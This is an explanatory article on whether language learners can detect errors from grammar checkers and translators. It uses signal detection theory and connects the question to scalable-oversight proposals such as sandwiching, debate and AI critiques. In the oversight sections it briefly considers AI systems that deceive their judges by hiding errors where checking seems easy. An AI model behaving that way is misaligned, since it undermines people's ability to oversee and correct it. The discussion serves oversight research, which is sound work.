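# Can users without domain competence catch model errors? Evidence from second-language learners

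## Language tools, their errors, and how error-catching is measured

In second-language research, a learner is someone who uses a language they have not mastered. Learners write with grammar checkers such as Grammarly, read with machine translators such as Google Translate, and now often do both with chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues note in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) that the Google Translate app alone had over a billion installations by 2021. All of these tools make mistakes. A fluent speaker can often see them, but a learner may lack the knowledge to do so. Whether learners can catch these errors anyway, and with what help, matters to anyone who teaches or uses a second language. It also matters for AI safety, where people have to judge the work of AI systems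 that know more than they do.

Suppose Mei, whose first language is Chinese, correctly writes "I am used to working at night" in an English job application. Her grammar checker underlines "working" and suggests "work". Mei learned early on that "to" goes with the plain form of the verb, so the suggestion seems to follow a rule she already knows, and she accepts it.

Suppose that Tom, an English speaker with a year of German, gets a letter from his landlord in Berlin with the sentence "Sie müssen das Formular nicht unterschreiben." It means that he does not have to sign the form, but his translator returns "You must not sign the form." The English is flawless, and Tom's year of German makes him trust the translation more, because he recognises *müssen* and *nicht* and takes them for "must" and "not".

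Learners can have little time to check suggestions like these. *Accurate but Natural?* (2026) describes English classes in which 120 Japanese pupils aged 14 to 16 used a writing chatbot three or four times a week for about four months. They had ten to twenty minutes per session for both writing and feedback.

### What the tools propose and how they go wrong

A grammar checker marks a stretch of text and usually offers a replacement. *Automated written corrective feedback* (Ranalli and Yamashita, 2022) describes two ways of building one. The older checker in Microsoft Word parses each sentence into a tree, converts the tree into a representation of the sentence's logical form, and applies rules that linguists wrote by hand. This method can catch a singular subject with a plural verb, but it works badly for articles and prepositions, where the right choice depends on the neighbouring words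 and on what the writer means. Articles and prepositions are among the most common difficulties for learners of English. Newer checkers handle them by estimating which word is most probable in the context. Grammarly combines rules with such statistics.

A checker can flag text that was already right (a false alarm, as in Mei's case), propose a wrong repair for a real error, or miss an error. Ranalli and Yamashita ran 68 placement-test essays by international students at an American university through Grammarly and Word, and checked every flag by hand. Their version of Grammarly predates its 2019 web interface. Of Grammarly's 1,412 flags, 88% marked a real error of the kind named, and 83% of its corrections were appropriate. Word's figures were 92% and 81%, on 780 flags. About one Grammarly flag in eight was a false alarm or a misdiagnosis. For instance, one student had written "adolescent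 failed to recognize" where the context called for "adolescents", and Grammarly treated the noun as singular and proposed "the adolescent". A learner who accepts that correction replaces one error with another that is harder to see.

Misses were far more common than bad flags. Grammarly caught 86% of the spelling errors in those essays, but only 47% of the article errors and 33% of the preposition errors. The dissertation *Automated writing evaluation for formative second language assessment* found a similar pattern in 53 drafts by second-language students, where 92% of Grammarly's flags were right but the tool missed about half of the errors that human annotators found. Developers choose this balance because catching more errors means flagging more correct phrases, and they think false alarms harm learners more than misses do. Learners therefore have much less reason to believe that an unmarked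 sentence is correct than that a marked one contains an error.

Language models propose larger edits, often a rewritten passage in which the learner has to work out what changed and why. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, distinguish minimal edits, which fix errors and leave the rest alone, from fluency edits, which reshape a sentence until it sounds native. They gave seven models, several of them from 2026, a plain instruction to correct all errors in student writing. The models found many errors, but precision (the share of their edits that matched the human annotators') often fell below 45%. Some of the extra edits are harmless, such as synonym swaps or polish that a teacher would call a matter of taste, but a learner cannot easily tell these preferences from corrections. Telling the models to edit as little as possible raised precision but lowered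 the share of errors they found by 6 to 22 percentage points.

Models seem to make the opposite mistake when asked to judge a sentence instead of fixing it. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark covering many languages, they performed near chance at deciding whether a sentence was grammatical, and they accepted ungrammatical sentences more often than they rejected grammatical ones. The two benchmarks differ in languages as well as in task, so the comparison is loose. Still, a learner may well get needless changes when asking a model to correct a sentence, and may get false reassurance when asking whether it is right.

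Translators distinguish fluency from adequacy. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) defines fluency as whether the output is grammatical and natural in its own language, and adequacy as how far it preserves the meaning of the source. A reader can judge fluency largely from the output, but judging adequacy also requires the source. A perfectly fluent translation can leave something out, reverse who did what to whom, change a name or add a claim. It can also resolve an ambiguity in the source. In "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", the proposal could be either man's, so a translation that specifies whose it was adds information.

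Xiao and colleagues built examples of both kinds for an experiment on Spanish messages. They rendered *instrumento de cuerda*, a stringed instrument, as "a bristle instrument", an oddity that warns the reader even without any Spanish. They rendered *Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas*, "I stepped on letters and signs of many languages", as "Write letters and signs of many languages". Nothing in that English sentence gives away that the speaker was describing a floor. (The labels are not perfectly clean. "Bristle" gets the meaning wrong too, but a reader can guess what lies behind it.)

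The errors a learner can see therefore depend partly on the direction of translation. Tom, reading German through English, can judge the fluency of the output but has to trust its adequacy. Someone translating their own words into a language they half know is sure of what they meant, but may be unable to tell whether the output says it, or even whether it reads well. Language models can cause the same problem for writers without any translation. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), gpt-5-mini's revisions of student essays changed the meaning more than people's revisions of the same essays did, according to an automatic measure, even when the model was instructed to make minimal edits.

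### Noticing, rejecting, repairing, distrusting

Studies often merge several meanings of "catching" an error. A learner notices an error by seeing that something is wrong, rejects the output by declining to use it, and repairs the error by replacing it with something correct. A learner can also distrust the tool in general without having spotted a particular mistake.

Noticing an error, rejecting the output and knowing the correction can easily occur separately. Mei might feel that "used to work at night" sounds odd but accept it because she trusts the checker more than her own ear. Tom might reject a good translation because the previous one embarrassed him. Or he might see that a sentence contradicts the rest of the letter but not know what it should say.

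A corrected sentence is unreliable evidence that a learner noticed the error, since the learner can copy the correction. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026) notes, in a discussion of language teaching, that a correction may show that the learner took in the feedback or may be mechanical repetition. The paper also cites Schachter's 1974 finding that learners may avoid structures they find difficult, which leaves text that is accurate but too simple. Similarly, a learner who deletes an underlined clause leaves no marked error, but may not have judged whether the clause was wrong.

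The dissertation on Grammarly followed two college students revising a draft. One questioned the tool's advice but did little to verify it, while the other accepted the advice blindly. Both made moderate changes, so a researcher who saw only the finished drafts could have taken them for the same kind of user.

Xiao and colleagues asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington to rate each translation, then choose which of two pictures matched the Spanish message, then state their confidence in that choice. At the end, the visitors also said how willing they were to use the translator again. Recording these answers separately makes it possible to identify people who doubt a translation but act on it anyway.

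### Counting right and wrong suggestions apart

The simplest measure of what users do is the acceptance rate, the share of a tool's suggestions that they act on. The overall rate doesn't show whether users can tell good suggestions from bad. If a class accepts 84% of a checker's corrections, the students may be judging each one, or they may be accepting nearly everything they see. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, uses a definition under which reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Acting on incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Measuring them requires two separate rates, the share of right suggestions that the user accepts (H) and the share of wrong ones that the user accepts (F). A translation also counts as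 a suggestion, and the user accepts it by using it unchanged.

Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, turns these two shares into two scores:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into the point on the bell curve with that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations above or below the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1, 16% about −1, and 98% about +2. A percentage-point change therefore counts for more near the ends, so going from 84% to 98% raises z by about as much as going from 50% to 84%.

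The formulas assume that each suggestion gives the user an impression of how right it looks, and that the user accepts suggestions that look better than some threshold. Impressions are noisy, so some wrong suggestions look good and some right ones look bad, but for a user with any relevant knowledge the right ones look better on average. Discrimination, or d′, is the distance between the average impression from right suggestions and the average from wrong ones, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, or c, describes where the threshold is. When c is zero, the threshold is midway between the two averages. A negative c means the user is generally ready to accept suggestions, and a positive c means the user is generally reluctant to.

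Here are two invented users of a checker whose suggestions are right 88% of the time.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| H (right suggestions accepted) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| F (wrong suggestions accepted) | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| d′ | about 2 | 0 |
| c | 0 | about −1 |
| Overall acceptance rate | 76% | 84% |

The acceptance rates differ by eight points, yet A rejects most of the wrong suggestions, while B cannot tell them from right ones. Accuracy is no better a measure of error-catching. A makes the right decision 84% of the time, but a third person who accepted every suggestion without reading it would score 88%, because the tool is usually right. That person would catch no errors, though accepting everything may be a sensible policy for someone in a hurry.

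*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study outside language learning, shows the same separation in real data. It compared several interfaces for AI advice that was correct in 75% of cases. People followed 67.8% of the correct advice and 56.2% of the incorrect advice under one interface, and 77.4% and 64.6% under another. By the formulas above, d′ was roughly 0.3 under the first and 0.4 under the second, so discrimination was poor under both and barely changed, while c fell from about −0.3 to −0.6. The rise in overall acceptance from about 65% to 74% therefore mostly reflects a greater readiness to accept advice, rather than better discrimination.

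Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed signal detection as a framework for people who oversee AI, and Zijlstra and Payne (2025), in *Effects of trust and perceived self-efficacy on aided judgement*, adapted it to advice on spelling and grammar. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied it to ten sets of decisions, from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. Their term for F, the "false alarm rate", refers to the user's false alarms, not a grammar checker's. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgement, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These rates give a low d′, about 0.4, and a clearly positive c. But a learner facing a correction may have no first judgement to defend, so there is no reason to expect the same reluctance to switch.

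A study that shows learners only wrong suggestions can measure only F, so it cannot separate poor discrimination from a general habit of accepting. Also, z is undefined at 0% and 100%, which learners can easily reach in the many experiments that contain only a handful of wrong suggestions. If a learner accepts all five, researchers commonly count that as four and a half out of five. These scores don't cover errors the checker misses, because there is no suggestion to accept or reject. The relevant measure for those is how many the learner finds alone.

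### The link to scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot reliably judge unaided. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares this with a 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues, in which human oversight is in limited supply. Evidence from language learners is relevant to the first problem, where the supervisor lacks skill. The best-known proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides between them. These methods are still experimental, and *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading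 AI company using one in production.

To test these methods, researchers need tasks where somebody knows the answer. Bowman and colleagues build on sandwiching, a design Cotra proposed in 2021, in which the model's ability falls between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts grade the result only at the end. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the same roles for software, with a user who describes a program in ordinary language and cannot reliably check the resulting code.

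A learner using a translation tool is in much the same position as the non-expert. The tool is better at German than Tom, who wants an accurate reading but cannot verify one. A teacher or any fluent speaker can later say which of his decisions were right. The tool is not trying to deceive him, as some future AI systems might, but he may be tempted to defer to it too readily, which safety researchers already worry about in human judges. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) argues that people are more likely to defer to a system when they should not if they believe it knows more than they do, as Tom correctly believes of the tool.

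## Three answers to the question, and where they disagree

Researchers have given three main answers to whether people can catch errors in work they could not have done themselves. On the same-knowledge view, catching an error takes the same knowledge as avoiding it, so the learners who most need to catch errors are the least able to. On the easier-to-judge view, people can tell good work from bad even if they could not do the work themselves. On the assistance view, learners miss many errors when they work alone, but suitable help can make up for the knowledge they lack. Most of these arguments come from work on self-assessment or AI safety, so applying them to language learners often requires a further inference.

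### The same-knowledge view

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, used grammar as their example. The skills that let someone construct a grammatical sentence, they argued, are the same skills that let someone recognise one, and therefore tell whether a sentence contains a mistake. For learners, the argument goes like this:

1. To tell whether a correction is right, a learner has to know the rule or usage it concerns.
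2. A learner who knew that rule or usage would mostly not have needed the correction.
3. So a tool's errors are hardest to catch exactly where the learner depends on the tool most.

Mei's case is worse than this because she has a false rule about "to", not just a gap in her knowledge. She would tend to accept wrong suggestions about this rule and reject right ones, which would give her a negative d′ on those suggestions.

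Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024) make a similar claim about translation in *AI-Resilient Interfaces*, which examines how software can help people notice an AI system's choices and judge them well. For machine translation, they call the user's language skills "the most critical factor". Someone who doesn't know the other language will struggle to identify any mistake, someone who knows a little may notice egregious ones, and an experienced speaker may pick up on subtle choices. This is their assessment of translation software in general, and they did not test it on users.

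Kruger and Dunning gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a grammar test of twenty sentences. Each sentence had an underlined part, and the students decided whether it was correct or which of four rewordings should replace it. The weakest quarter scored at the 10th percentile on average but put their own performance at the 61st. A few weeks later, the weakest and strongest students each graded five other students' tests. The correlation between the grades they gave and the true scores averaged 0.37 for the weak students and 0.66 for the strong ones. The weak students judged other people's grammar less accurately, but not at random.

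In another of their experiments, on logic puzzles, some students received about ten minutes of training after taking the test. Among the students who had done worst, those who were trained correctly judged whether their answers were right or wrong on 9.3 of 10 questions on average, compared with 3.5 for those who weren't. This fits the same-knowledge view well, since learning the subject helped people see their errors.

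The overconfidence of weak performers is known as the Dunning–Kruger effect, but part of the explanation for it is now in doubt. People who get a low score partly through bad luck will seem to overestimate themselves even if their self-knowledge is ordinary. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) gave 151 current and former university students visual puzzles with two possible answers each, and asked how confident they were after each one. The researchers measured how well people told correct solutions from incorrect ones (d′) and how well people's confidence separated their own right answers from their wrong ones (meta-d′). The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ shows how much of the information people had for solving the puzzles also informed their confidence. Poor performers had a lower meta-d′ and were appropriately less confident than good performers, but the ratio was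 unrelated to skill.

The same-knowledge view is compatible with this result because it requires only that unskilled people have less information to monitor themselves with, not that they are bad at monitoring. McIntosh and colleagues found that they did have less information. Weak learners may even know that they are weak, but a general doubt changes only their response bias. If Mei distrusts her own English, she will accept whatever the checker proposes.

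A more serious problem for the view is that the knowledge may not be the same. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* (2023), a review of how well doctors assess themselves, says only that in most domains the knowledge needed for monitoring is often the same as, or at least similar to, the knowledge needed for performing. If it is only similar, a learner might know enough to judge a sentence but not enough to write it.

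### The easier-to-judge view

Second-language research gives this view its best support, because learners generally understand more words than they can use. *The impact of chatbots based on large language models* (2024) gives the example of a learner who can translate the English word "computer" but struggles to produce it. The word is in the learner's receptive vocabulary but not yet in their productive vocabulary. According to *Investigating lexical knowledge and lexical processing*, receptive knowledge may require only a connection between a word's form and its meaning, so a learner with partial knowledge of a word may recognise it without being able to recall it. *The effects of EFL wordlist and proficiency on vocabulary knowledge* (2024) divides vocabulary tests into tests of recognition, such as choosing a translation from a list, and tests of recall, each with a passive and an active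 form.

Deciding whether to accept a suggestion looks much more like recognition than recall. Suppose Mei wants to write that she is reluctant to move, but can't think of the word "reluctant". If a chatbot suggests "relevant to move", she can reject it because she knows what "relevant" means. If it suggests "reluctant", she may recognise the word at once.

Learners also have two sources of evidence that don't depend on their command of the language. When writing, they know what they meant, which no tool can determine for certain, and when reading, they can compare a sentence with its surroundings. If the landlord's letter continued "but you may if you wish", the translation "You must not sign the form" would contradict what followed, and Tom could see this without knowing any German.

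The vocabulary research supports the view less well for grammar. *Learning English vocabulary from word cards* (2022) follows the linguist Paul Nation in dividing knowledge of a word into form, meaning and use, which includes the word's grammar and the words it goes with. "I am used to work at night" is wrong, but a learner can understand it as easily as the correct version, so knowing what the words mean doesn't help Mei choose between the two versions. A multiple-choice test also normally includes a right answer, while a grammar checker's suggestion may be wrong.

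Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued more generally that if evaluation is easier than generation, people could hand much of AI safety research to AI systems and concentrate on checking it. His *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) gives examples from many fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, buyers can compare smartphones they could not build, and employers can assess their staff in far less time than the staff spend working. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* adds sudoku, which is slow to solve but trivial to check, and a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though people can quickly see that it works.

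Leike's most detailed case is academic research. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, typically takes over 1,000 hours, and four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when separate committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them. This is decent evidence that quick reviews are somewhat informative, but two committees can make the same mistake, and at a conference that rejects most submissions they would often agree by chance. The reviewers were also experts, unlike Mei and Tom.

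Leike also names exceptions, such as signatures, where writing your own is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot tell what is in the pills without expensive lab equipment, and poor products often flood the market. He warns that evaluation may also become much harder when somebody has designed the work to deceive, or when the evaluator gets no feedback from the real world, as with code that is too dangerous to run. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he narrowed the claim, saying evaluation is easier "for a lot of tasks that we care about".

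Mei seems more like someone buying supplements than someone buying a phone. A phone buyer will notice if the battery runs down by noon. If an employer doesn't answer Mei's application, she will probably never know whether her English was part of the reason.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has replied that verification is not easier than generation in general. The intuition that it is easier comes partly from P versus NP, a question in computer science. P is roughly the class of problems that are easy to solve, and NP the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NP are not in P, that is, that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve. But NP includes only problems that are easy to check, so the conjecture gives no reason to think that most problems are easy to check.

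Wentworth's counterexample uses computer programs that eventually stop. Writing one is trivial, since it can just print one word and end. But no procedure can check, for every program, whether it will stop.

A good answer to this is that people who delegate work can refuse whatever they can't check. Someone who asks for a program that stops, and gets one whose behaviour is unclear, can ask for a simpler one. Mei could likewise turn down every chatbot sentence she doesn't fully understand, though this would leave her with rather plain English. But she would have to know which sentences she can't check, and she accepted "used to work" because she thought she could check it. The policy is weaker still against a system that is trying to mislead, since it would place its errors in work that seems easy to check.

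Much of this dispute depends on what the person has to verify. Mei would have to judge every phrase on a page of English correctly to confirm that it contains no errors, but she may need only a dictionary to confirm that one particular phrase is wrong. Someone can therefore doubt that evaluation is easy in general and still think that checking a specific criticism is easy, and the assistance view starts from this position.

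### The assistance view

Someone who holds this view can accept that unaided learners do badly. The argument instead assumes that some person or system can find the error and has a reason to point it out, and that the learner can check what they are told.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) begins with tasks of increasing difficulty. People can do some tasks themselves. For others, such as a robot's backflip, they can only judge the result. For harder tasks still, they can judge the result only after somebody has pointed out its flaws. But the criticism may also have flaws that somebody has to point out, and so on.

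Debate is the most extreme version of this approach. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program with superhuman skill, is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play the best reply it can find, the first copy can answer, and so on until the game ends. The two programs have then replaced a question about the move with one about who has the higher score, which the novice can answer without being good at Go.

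They also give a mathematical version, in which a fast algorithm H replaces the human judge and returns yes or no:

- H(q): the judge answers question q alone.
- ∃x H(q, x): one system finds an answer x that the judge accepts.
- ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y): one system finds an answer x that the judge accepts whatever objection y the opponent raises.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". The judge can settle the problems in NP with a single system. Adding an opponent, with perfect play and enough turns, lets the judge settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take an extremely long time. PSPACE includes NP and is widely believed to be much larger.

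Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, and it leaves out most of what could go wrong with a human judge. Unlike the algorithm H, a person can get tired or mistake a persuasive statement for a true one. In their one formal experiment, on recognising handwritten digits, the judge was also a program.

A debate might help Tom. A second model could object that *müssen* with *nicht* means "don't have to" and refer him to a dictionary entry with an example, which he could read even though he didn't know the rule. But if the two models disagreed about whether his reply would sound cold to a German landlord, he would have nothing comparable to look up. Irving and colleagues similarly worry that sophisticated arguments may depend on concepts the judge can't understand, and that a judge who already believes something false may not give it up. They conclude that whether people are good enough judges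 is an empirical question.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tried a simpler form of help in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, in which a model writes criticisms of a text and a person decides which are valid. They say the method depends on the assumption that evaluating the help is simpler than evaluating the original work, and give the example that "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs".

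Researchers trained models to criticise short summaries of stories and articles, then asked people to look for flaws in the summaries with and without the models' criticisms. People found about 50% more flaws with the criticisms. When someone had written a summary to mislead, people with the criticisms found the intended flaws 50% more often.

This was an important early result, but it doesn't show that help can replace missing knowledge. Leike notes that the task isn't hard for people, and suggests that the people checking the summaries may not have been very careful. If so, the criticisms made up for a lack of attention. A learner who has never met a construction needs more than a reminder to look again. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that even their larger models didn't express all their relevant knowledge about flaws as criticisms. A learner therefore can't assume that a sentence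 is correct when the model doesn't criticize it, just as they can't when a grammar checker leaves it unmarked.

Glassman and colleagues raise another difficulty. If a second AI system points out the first one's mistakes, the user has to check the second system too, and it may sound confident when it is wrong. Supporters of assistance can reply that a specific objection is easier to check than a whole text. That is plausible for users who know the subject, but the main thing supporters have to show is that it also holds for users who don't.

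Learners already have some help of this kind. Back-translation turns a translation back into the language the user knows, and quality estimation automatically predicts how good a translation is. Researchers can use either to test the assistance view on learners.

### Five questions that divide the views

The three views lead to different expectations about what studies of learners should find.

| Question | Same-knowledge view | Easier-to-judge view | Assistance view |
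|---|---|---|---|
| Do learners discriminate at all between right and wrong suggestions? | Only on points of language they already know | Yes, even on language they could not produce | Poorly, when they work alone |
| Does proficiency predict discrimination? | Strongly | Less strongly, because context and intended meaning also help | Strongly without help, less so with it |
| Does knowledge still work once a tool has given advice? | Yes | Yes, and seeing a suggestion may help | Yes for small, specific claims, but perhaps not for whole answers |
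| Can help replace knowledge? | No, unless it teaches the missing knowledge | Partly, though many errors need no special help | Yes, if the learner can check the help |
| Do the results hold outside language? | Yes, wherever judging takes expertise | Where people can see results, as when they run a program | Where a dispute comes down to steps that a non-expert can check |

An average d′ above zero would not refute the same-knowledge view, because most learners know a good deal of the language and can use it to judge. Suggestions on points that the same learners get wrong when they write alone are a better test. If learners can still tell right suggestions from wrong ones on those points, then recognising a correct form takes less knowledge than producing it.

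How much proficiency helps depends on the type of error. Under the easier-to-judge view, even weak readers should catch a mistranslation that contradicts the rest of a letter. Strong readers should have a larger advantage when the mistranslation fits its context, because only knowledge of the source language can reveal it then.

The same-knowledge view and the easier-to-judge view, at least in their simple forms, both depend on people using the relevant knowledge they have, so both could fail if learners defer to wrong advice. Researchers can test this by asking learners about a sentence first without a tool and then with a tool that gives a wrong correction. If many learners answer correctly alone and then accept the correction, knowledge may be necessary for catching errors, but it isn't sufficient. This result would also be a problem for the assistance view, because a learner who defers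 to a confident checker might also defer to a confident critic.

Studies of help need to measure discrimination, meaning how well learners tell correct translations from incorrect ones, because a warning may only make Tom more reluctant to accept any translation. They also need to test whether he can catch the same error a week later without the warning. If he can, the help has taught him some German, which is easy to reconcile with the same-knowledge view. A learner who keeps making good decisions with the help but never acquires the knowledge would be harder to reconcile with that view.

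Language may be an unusually easy subject for non-experts to check. Tom has a year of German, a dictionary and complete command of the language he is translating into. Someone assessing a legal argument or a piece of code may have nothing equivalent to that command, although they can often run the code and see what happens.

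## How often learners act on wrong grammar corrections

To measure whether learners can tell right corrections from wrong ones, researchers have to grade every flag from a grammar checker and record how the writer responded. Lavolette, Polio and Kahng (2015), in *The Accuracy of Computer-Assisted Feedback and Students' Responses to It*, did both for 32 students at an American university. The students acted on 73% of the right flags and 56% of the flags that marked correct text, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. Most other studies of learners and grammar tools, including the newer ones on chatbots, record what learners accepted or rejected without checking which suggestions were right.

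### The Criterion study

Most of the students were Chinese-speaking undergraduates. They used Criterion, a program from Educational Testing Service that underlines suspected errors and names their type, usually with a brief grammatical explanation. It sometimes suggests the correct form, but writers usually have to work out the correction themselves. Acting on a flag therefore took more effort than clicking on a replacement, which is what Mei did.

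In an initial training session of about 70 minutes, the researchers taught the students to use the software, told them that its feedback was not always accurate, and showed them examples of correct flags, mislabeled errors and flags on correct text. Each student then wrote four essays over the semester, with 40 minutes to write each one and 20 minutes to revise it. Half of the students got the feedback immediately and half got it one to three weeks later, but the timing made no significant difference to how often they acted on it.

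Two of the researchers graded 1,540 Criterion flags from drafts and revisions of the first and last essays. They judged 75% correct. Another 14% marked a real error but mislabelled it, and 11% marked text that was already correct. For example, Criterion labelled "This shouldn't stop us from looking for guidelines along the way" a sentence fragment.

Accuracy varied widely by type of error. Flags for capital letters were right 97% of the time, compared with 43% for flags for a wrong article. Ranalli and Yamashita report that Criterion's developers want at least 80% of a check's flags to be right in testing, but note that the figure can be much lower in real classes. They cite a 2017 classroom study in which only 51% of Criterion's flags for an extra comma were right.

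Lavolette and colleagues also looked for errors that Criterion missed. They divided ten randomly chosen essays into T-units, each a main clause with its dependent clauses. Criterion flagged nothing in 95 (46%) of the 206 T-units that contained an error. This understates the number of missed errors, because a T-unit with three errors and one flag did not count as missed. The researchers suspected that students would look only at the underlined parts and so overlook many errors in unmarked sentences, but they did not test this.

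For each flag on a student's first draft, the researchers recorded whether the student then made any change related to it.

| What the flag marked | Flags | Related changes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real error, correctly named | 808 | 587 | 73% |
| A real error, wrongly named | 138 | 100 | 72% |
| Correct text | 112 | 63 | 56% |

Taking the correctly named errors as right suggestions and the flags on correct text as wrong ones gives the two scores from signal detection theory:

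H = 587/808 ≈ 0.73, so z(H) ≈ 0.60

F = 63/112 ≈ 0.56, so z(F) ≈ 0.16

d′ ≈ 0.60 − 0.16 = 0.44

c ≈ −½(0.60 + 0.16) = −0.38

A d′ of 0.44 is low. Someone with that score who saw one right flag and one false alarm side by side would pick the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The negative c means that the students tended to act on flags, whether the flags were right or wrong.

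The students' limited ability to tell correct flags from false alarms did little to protect their essays. False alarms made up 10.6% of the flags in the table and prompted 8.4% of the changes students made. The students left 48 false alarms alone, but also 219 correct flags, so they passed over four or five real errors for every needless change they avoided. A student who acted on every flag would have changed more correct text, but could also have fixed many more mistakes.

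The students did no better than chance at spotting a wrong diagnosis. For example, one student wrote "he lead the army to win the war" instead of "led", and Criterion flagged a subject-verb agreement error. A student who follows that advice writes "he leads the army", which agrees with the subject but is still in the wrong tense. Students made related changes in response to 72% of such flags, almost exactly the rate for correct diagnoses. If these flags also count as wrong suggestions, F rises to 65% and d′ falls to about 0.2. Counting them this way is probably too harsh, since each flag drew attention to a real error and the student may have found the right repair while following the wrong explanation.

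### How much the Criterion figures can bear

Students made a related change in response to 56% of false alarms, but these changes were not necessarily harmful. A student might have replaced one correct phrase with another, and the researchers did not judge whether changes made the sentence better or worse. The share of false alarms that led to a new error is therefore smaller than 56%, by an unknown amount.

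A student can also respond to a correct flag and still get the sentence wrong. Lavolette and colleagues describe an earlier study of Criterion by Li and others, which covered only article errors. Students fixed 37% of the errors by following the program's suggestions, ignored 31%, tried and failed to fix 12%, and removed the remaining 20% by changing the content. Roughly one in four direct attempts to fix an error therefore failed, even though the flag was correct.

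Ignoring a false alarm also does not show that the student recognized it as wrong. Students ignored 27% of the correct flags too, presumably because they ran out of time, did not understand the label or did not care. They must have ignored some false alarms for the same reasons.

Pooling the students can also understate how well they distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones, because some students act on far more suggestions than others. In the Criterion study, individuals made related changes to between 16% and 96% of the right flags they received. Suppose one student accepts 93% of right suggestions and 69% of wrong ones, while another accepts 31% and 7%. Each has a d′ of about 1. If both see the same number of suggestions, their pooled rates are 62% and 38%, which give a d′ of only about 0.6. The average student in the study may therefore have had a d′ somewhat above the pooled 0.44.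 That estimate is also imprecise, because there were only 112 false alarms. If every response were independent, sampling error would leave d′ anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.7, and the range is probably wider because responses from the same student are not independent.

Students seem to have judged some of the flags themselves, because the type of error flagged probably explains little of the gap between how often they acted on right flags and on false alarms. False alarms were especially common for prepositions and spelling, and students responded to only about half of all flags of those types, so they could have ignored more false alarms without judging any individual flag. But by a rough calculation from the published counts, if students had responded to every flag at the usual rate for its type, they would have acted on about 70% of right flags and 67% of false alarms. The actual gap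 was much wider.

The scoring may have made the students more willing to act on corrections. Criterion scored every draft and revision, and the researchers kept the scores on because they thought wanting a higher one might motivate students to respond. But the students had also just had over an hour of training that included a warning about bad feedback, which most users of a grammar checker never get. The study had no untrained group, so it is unknown how much the warning helped.

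Over the semester, the share of correct flags that led to a related change rose from 66% on the first essay to 85% on the last in the group with immediate feedback, and from 69% to 79% in the other group. Lavolette and colleagues take this as improvement, which it may be, but they don't give the corresponding shares for false alarms. If those rose just as much, the students had only become more willing to do what the program suggested. The students' first drafts did not become more accurate.

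The false alarms also count against the simplest form of the same-knowledge view. Each one marked something the student had written correctly, such as Mei's "used to working". If judging a phrase takes the same knowledge as producing it, students should have kept most of these phrases, but they changed over half. Lavolette and colleagues suggest that students were not always sure their original version was right. This is plausible, since a learner can get a preposition right by imitating a phrase they have heard, and then be unable to justify it when software flags it. But some students may have known the form well and deferred to the program anyway. The study cannot separate these explanations because nobody asked the students about each phrase before they saw the flag.

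### How an accurate tool makes its users look good

Guo, Feng and Hua (2021) report a much more encouraging figure. Students of English as a foreign language who revised research writing with Grammarly correctly dealt with 85% of the passages it flagged, and their error scores fell significantly.

To see what this says about catching errors, let p be the share of a tool's suggestions that are right. A user handles a suggestion correctly by accepting it when it is right or rejecting it when it is wrong, so:

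share handled correctly = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

In the essays Ranalli and Yamashita studied, 88% of Grammarly's flags were right, though the share may have been different for Guo and colleagues. At that rate, a student who accepts 85% of right suggestions and 15% of wrong ones handles 85% of all suggestions correctly, with an excellent d′ of about 2. A student who accepts 96% of everything also handles 85% correctly, with a d′ of zero. A student who accepts right and wrong suggestions at the rates in the Criterion study handles only 69% correctly. That student tells right suggestions from wrong ones better than the student who accepts almost everything, but scores lower because they reject so many right suggestions.

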